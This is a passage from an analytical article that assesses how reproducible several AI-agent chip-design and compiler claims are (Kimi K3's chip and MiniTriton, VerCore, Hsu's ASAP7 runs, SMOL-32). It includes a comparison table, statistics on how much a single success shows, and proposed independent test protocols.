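| MiniTriton | released | unconfirmed | not named | weights and paid access | partly (ptxas is closed) | chart only; timings unconfirmed |
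| K3's chip | released, apparently as nano-kpu | unconfirmed | not named | weights and paid access | yes | summary figures; logs unconfirmed |
| VerCore | promised; release unconfirmed | requirements described | Verkor's own | not disclosed | cell library | summary figures |
| VerTQ | unconfirmed | printed | Verkor's own | unconfirmed | no (FPGA maker's software) | summary figures |
| Redwood | none announced | none announced | Architect Labs' own | unconfirmed | no (commercial tools) | speeds of board and Jetson, Jetson's power |
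| openTPU | released | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | own simulator and compiler | speed on the board |
| Hickey's chip | released | partly | rules published | Claude; versions not yet listed | yes | error ledger and token counts; no chip yet |

K3's two projects are among the easiest to check. Diogenes / Oratis found that both repositories use the MIT or Apache 2.0 license, both of which let anyone use and change the code. The model's license is stricter. Willison (2026) points out that a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. That requirement wouldn't stop a researcher from repeating the work.

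Few researchers could run K3 on their own machines, since its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. They can instead pay for access through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on July 27. Because the weights are public, the same model will still be available in five years, which nobody can promise for a model that only its developer runs.

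The most important missing detail about K3's projects is the prompt. A 48-hour autonomous run could start from "Design a chip that runs this model" or from ten pages on the multiplier array, the memory and the test plan, but the short prompt would leave K3 far more to work out.

Moonshot also doesn't name the agent framework used for the two projects. K3 scored 72.9 on the company's own coding benchmark with Moonshot's framework, Kimi Code, and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code, so the choice of framework may not always matter much. However, the framework is supposed to send all of K3's earlier reasoning back to it at every step, and Moonshot warns that the model's output may otherwise become "highly unstable". If outsiders failed to repeat the projects in a framework that doesn't do this, the failure would be weak evidence about K3's abilities.

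Only the companies behind VerCore, VerTQ and Redwood can repeat the original runs, because the agent frameworks are proprietary. Publishing VerCore's RTL would not let outsiders repeat its run, and openTPU's published files alone are not enough to repeat the work that produced it.

Hickey's project has the fullest public record. Hickey made both repositories public on August 16, and anyone can recheck each theorem with one command. The design files are also in Tiny Tapeout's public records. Some project records and the exact list of Claude versions are due when the paper is formally published.

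Yet Hickey's project may be the hardest to repeat, because he made design decisions in 20 recorded meetings with the agents, and another person would have decided differently. K3's chip has a thinner public record, but no human decisions interrupted the run, so others could start the same run once they had the prompt.

Code can be public without anyone having tested it. The newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* repeats Moonshot's result that MiniTriton matches or beats Triton on the L20, but adds no measurements. Digital Citizen notes that the comparison still needs independent verification.

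### Four layouts on one workstation

The best-documented repeat by an individual is of Verkor's processor work. *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* (Hsu, 2026) describes how Claude agents took small RISC-V processors from a written specification to finished layouts on Hsu's desktop computer. Hsu, an independent researcher, used an ordinary Claude subscription, Claude Code and open-source chip tools, and posted the paper in May 2026.

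For each run he wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines, started the agent and let it run without intervening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly all the work, while the more expensive Opus 4.6 only expanded the specification of the pipelined processor. The costs are what the recorded tokens would have cost at Anthropic's public prices.

| Run | Cell library | Target clock | Clock reached | Time | Cost |
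|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor, one instruction per cycle | SkyWater 130 nm | 100 MHz | 100 MHz | 66 min | $3.60 |
| Five-stage pipeline | SkyWater 130 nm | 100 MHz | 124 MHz | 46 min | $2.59 |
| The same pipeline | ASAP7 | 1.48 GHz | 1.50 GHz | 30 min | $2.70 |
| The same pipeline, faster target | ASAP7 | 1.56 GHz | 1.55 GHz | 12 min | $0.91 |

The third target, 676 picoseconds per cycle, equals the 1.48 GHz that VerCore had reached, so Hsu evidently set out to match Verkor. The layout met this target on the first attempt. The fourth run missed its target of 640 picoseconds by 6.65 picoseconds, and the headline speed of 1.55 GHz is the tool's calculation of how fast this layout would run. The slowest path checks whether an instruction needs a result that an earlier one has not yet written back. Shortening it would have required new RTL, which Hsu had ruled out for this run.

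Hsu's processor is simpler than VerCore in ways that make a high clock rate easier to reach. It has no multiplier, and it loses two cycles at every taken branch, while VerCore loses one. If 15% of instructions are taken branches and nothing else causes delays, Hsu's pipeline needs 1.30 cycles per instruction and VerCore needs 1.15. VerCore would then run programs about 8% faster, despite its slower clock. Hsu gives no CoreMark score, which would allow a direct comparison. His agent also started from an ASAP7 configuration that the layout tools include for a similar RISC-V processor.

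The tests were narrower too. Each processor passed the same 40 short programs, first as RTL and then as a simulated network of gates taken from the finished layout. The agent checked the simple processor against Spike, the independent simulator that Verkor also used, by comparing the number of instructions each had executed. The difference was 4,991 in every test, which Hsu attributes to Spike's communication with its host computer. He concludes that both executed the same sequence, but a constant difference doesn't prove that, because the two sides of a branch can contain the same number of instructions. The pipelined processor then had to complete instructions at the same addresses and in the same order as the simple one.

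Verkor's agent compared register contents and all memory traffic, which is stricter than comparing instruction addresses. If an addition gives a wrong result that never affects a branch, the list of instruction addresses still looks normal. Hsu's test programs check many of their own results, so they would probably have caught a gross error, but they try only a few values for each instruction.

### What the repeat cost

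Hsu counted $9.80 for the four runs, which is probably too low, most likely because his logs missed much of the output. They contain 406 calls to the models but only about 12,000 output tokens, or 30 per call. That is hardly enough for one command, and the pipeline's RTL alone has 742 lines. Hickey's agents, which also ran on Claude, averaged 762 output tokens per request over the period he metered. At that average, Hsu's total would be about $14.

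The correction makes little difference. Hsu estimates that Verkor used tens of billions of tokens, while his own runs used about 25 million. He calls the difference roughly four orders of magnitude, but his figures give a factor of 400 to 4,000. Verkor's agent spent some of its tokens on work that Hsu left out, including the multiplier, the stricter comparisons with Spike and complete layouts of several variants. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference comes from Verkor's framework being less efficient.

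Hsu's result makes VerCore's clock rate more believable, because an agent with no access to Verkor's framework reached the same speed in the same library. It also suggests that designing a five-stage RISC-V pipeline is fairly easy for current models, so VerCore is weaker evidence of an exceptional agent than it first seemed. In both cases, the models may have already known this kind of processor from their training data. Hsu's runs don't confirm VerCore's CoreMark score, and they provide no evidence about VerTQ, a much less familiar design.

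Others can't yet repeat Hsu's runs exactly. When he posted the paper, he had not released the specifications or scripts, which he plans to publish with a related paper under review. But the model and tools are public, so anyone can write a similar specification and try.

### A processor for a language model

The engineer cpldcpu gave a public model, Claude Opus 4.5, a task closer to K3's. The model designed a processor called SMOL-32 and the firmware the processor needs to run a small language model. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, eight months before K3.

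SMOL-32 supports the general claim behind K3's chip and Redwood, that a model can design hardware for running language models and write matching software. Getting the hardware and software to work together is a real test, since many of the agents in HSCO-Bench failed at that step. The project doesn't confirm Moonshot's figures for the chip's area or speed, and it can't show that K3 worked for 48 hours without help.

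### What one success says about the next attempt

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that *n* attempts all succeed is *pⁿ*. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, so the lowest value they can't reject is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes without a failure | Lowest success rate compatible with the result |
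|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success in one attempt is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, though the true rate may well be much higher.

Even that bound assumes the developer made only one attempt. If a company makes ten attempts and announces a chip if at least one works, the relevant probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, and the lowest compatible success rate drops to 0.5%. Moonshot writes that K3 produced its chip in a single run, which leaves open how many other runs failed. Verkor's run for VerCore clearly wasn't its first.

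Hsu's four layouts aren't four independent successes either, since three use the same RTL. Hsu reports better evidence from an earlier series of ten runs, which all ended in a layout that met the geometric rules, after an average of 2.8 RTL bugs per run. That supports a success rate of at least 74%. It doesn't show how often the layouts also met their timing targets, or how the agent would do on an unfamiliar circuit. The bugs suggest that the agent relied heavily on test results to correct itself, so its success rate would probably be lower on tasks with poor tests.

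Even with a low success rate, an agent could be cheap compared with a team of engineers. At the corrected rate of spending in Hsu's runs, 48 hours of work would cost about $270. That is a reasonable first estimate for K3, whose list prices for new input, repeated input and output are the same as those Hsu used for Sonnet, though an agent that runs many sub-agents at once would spend more. With a 5% success rate, a user would need 20 attempts on average, or about $5,400 for a working design.

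Repeated attempts only help if the user can recognize a successful one, so users with weak tests need a reliable agent. Suppose 5% of an agent's designs are correct, and the tests pass every correct design along with 5% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 correct designs and about 48 faulty ones would pass, so almost half of the passing designs would be faulty. If 90% of the designs were correct, only about one in 180 passing designs would be faulty.

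### How to settle the L20 claim

MiniTriton's code is public, so testing its speed doesn't require K3, the prompts or Moonshot's help. A convincing test would go through these steps:

1. Take MiniTriton from one named version of its repository, and publish the versions of Triton, PyTorch, Nvidia's driver and ptxas. Triton comes with its own copy of ptxas, so make both compilers use the same one.
2. List the kernels, input sizes and number formats before timing anything. Vector addition, softmax and RMSNorm would test memory use. Matrix multiplication in full 32-bit precision, TF32 and 16-bit formats would test both the CUDA cores and the Tensor Cores. Include awkward sizes such as 4,095, and report every kernel that MiniTriton can't compile.
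3. Tune the baselines on the L20 itself. Let Triton choose from a list of tile sizes, run torch.compile in its most thorough mode, and add cuBLAS for the multiplications. Give MiniTriton the same number of trials.
4. Check the outputs against a 64-bit calculation, using inputs generated only after fixing the code. Include negative, very large and very small numbers, and hold every program to the same error limit.
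5. Fix the GPU's clock, clear the cache before each timed run and discard the first few runs. Then time every kernel 100 times in each of ten separate sessions, and publish all the timings along with their spread.
6. Repeat everything on a second GPU, preferably an H100, which should also be able to run MiniTriton's PTX.

The testers also have to decide in advance what "on par" means, for instance a running time within 3% of Triton's. Ten sessions are enough to test this if a kernel's average time varies by about 2% from session to session, which gives the comparison between two programs a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. A measured slowdown of 1% would then mean a true difference between roughly 1% faster and 3% slower, just within the 3% limit. If the times varied by 5%, the margin would be 4.7 points, and the testers would need about 60 sessions to get the same precision.

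The 16-bit multiplication would be the most informative result, because it tests the Tensor Core claim. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the roofline minimum is 1.15 milliseconds. The claim would hold if tuned Triton took 1.35 milliseconds and MiniTriton took 1.38. If MiniTriton took 2 milliseconds but matched Triton on vector addition, K3 would have written a sound compiler that did not yet use the Tensor Cores efficiently, which is the difficult part.

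Results should be reported separately for each kernel, because an average could hide a large loss on the Tensor Cores among many easy ties on memory-limited kernels.

### Rerunning the 48-hour chip

If nano-kpu contains the chip's complete RTL and layout scripts, outsiders can start with the existing design. They can check whether the SRAM is made of placeholder blocks, then rebuild the layout with fixed tool versions and compare its area and clock rate with Moonshot's figures.

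Outsiders can check that the chip works by simulating its gates on new text and comparing the token scores with those from a trusted software version of the nano model. The same simulation gives the chip's speed.

Measuring K3's reliability would require new runs, and Moonshot would first have to publish the prompt and name the framework. An outside group could then start ten runs, each with a 48-hour limit and no messages from people, and publish every log, including those of failed runs. The group should set the limits for area, clock rate and speed beforehand and keep its test texts where the agent can't read them. By the estimate above, model access for all ten runs would cost about $2,700. Ten successes would support a success rate of at least 74%, nine at least 61% and five at least 22%, compared with 5% for a single successful run on its own.

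An agent with internet access could now download the finished chip design from the released repository, so the group would have to block that access or ask for a chip that runs a different small model. Using K3's published weights would also help. They came out at about the same time as the repository, so K3 is unlikely to have seen the finished design in training, whereas later models may have.
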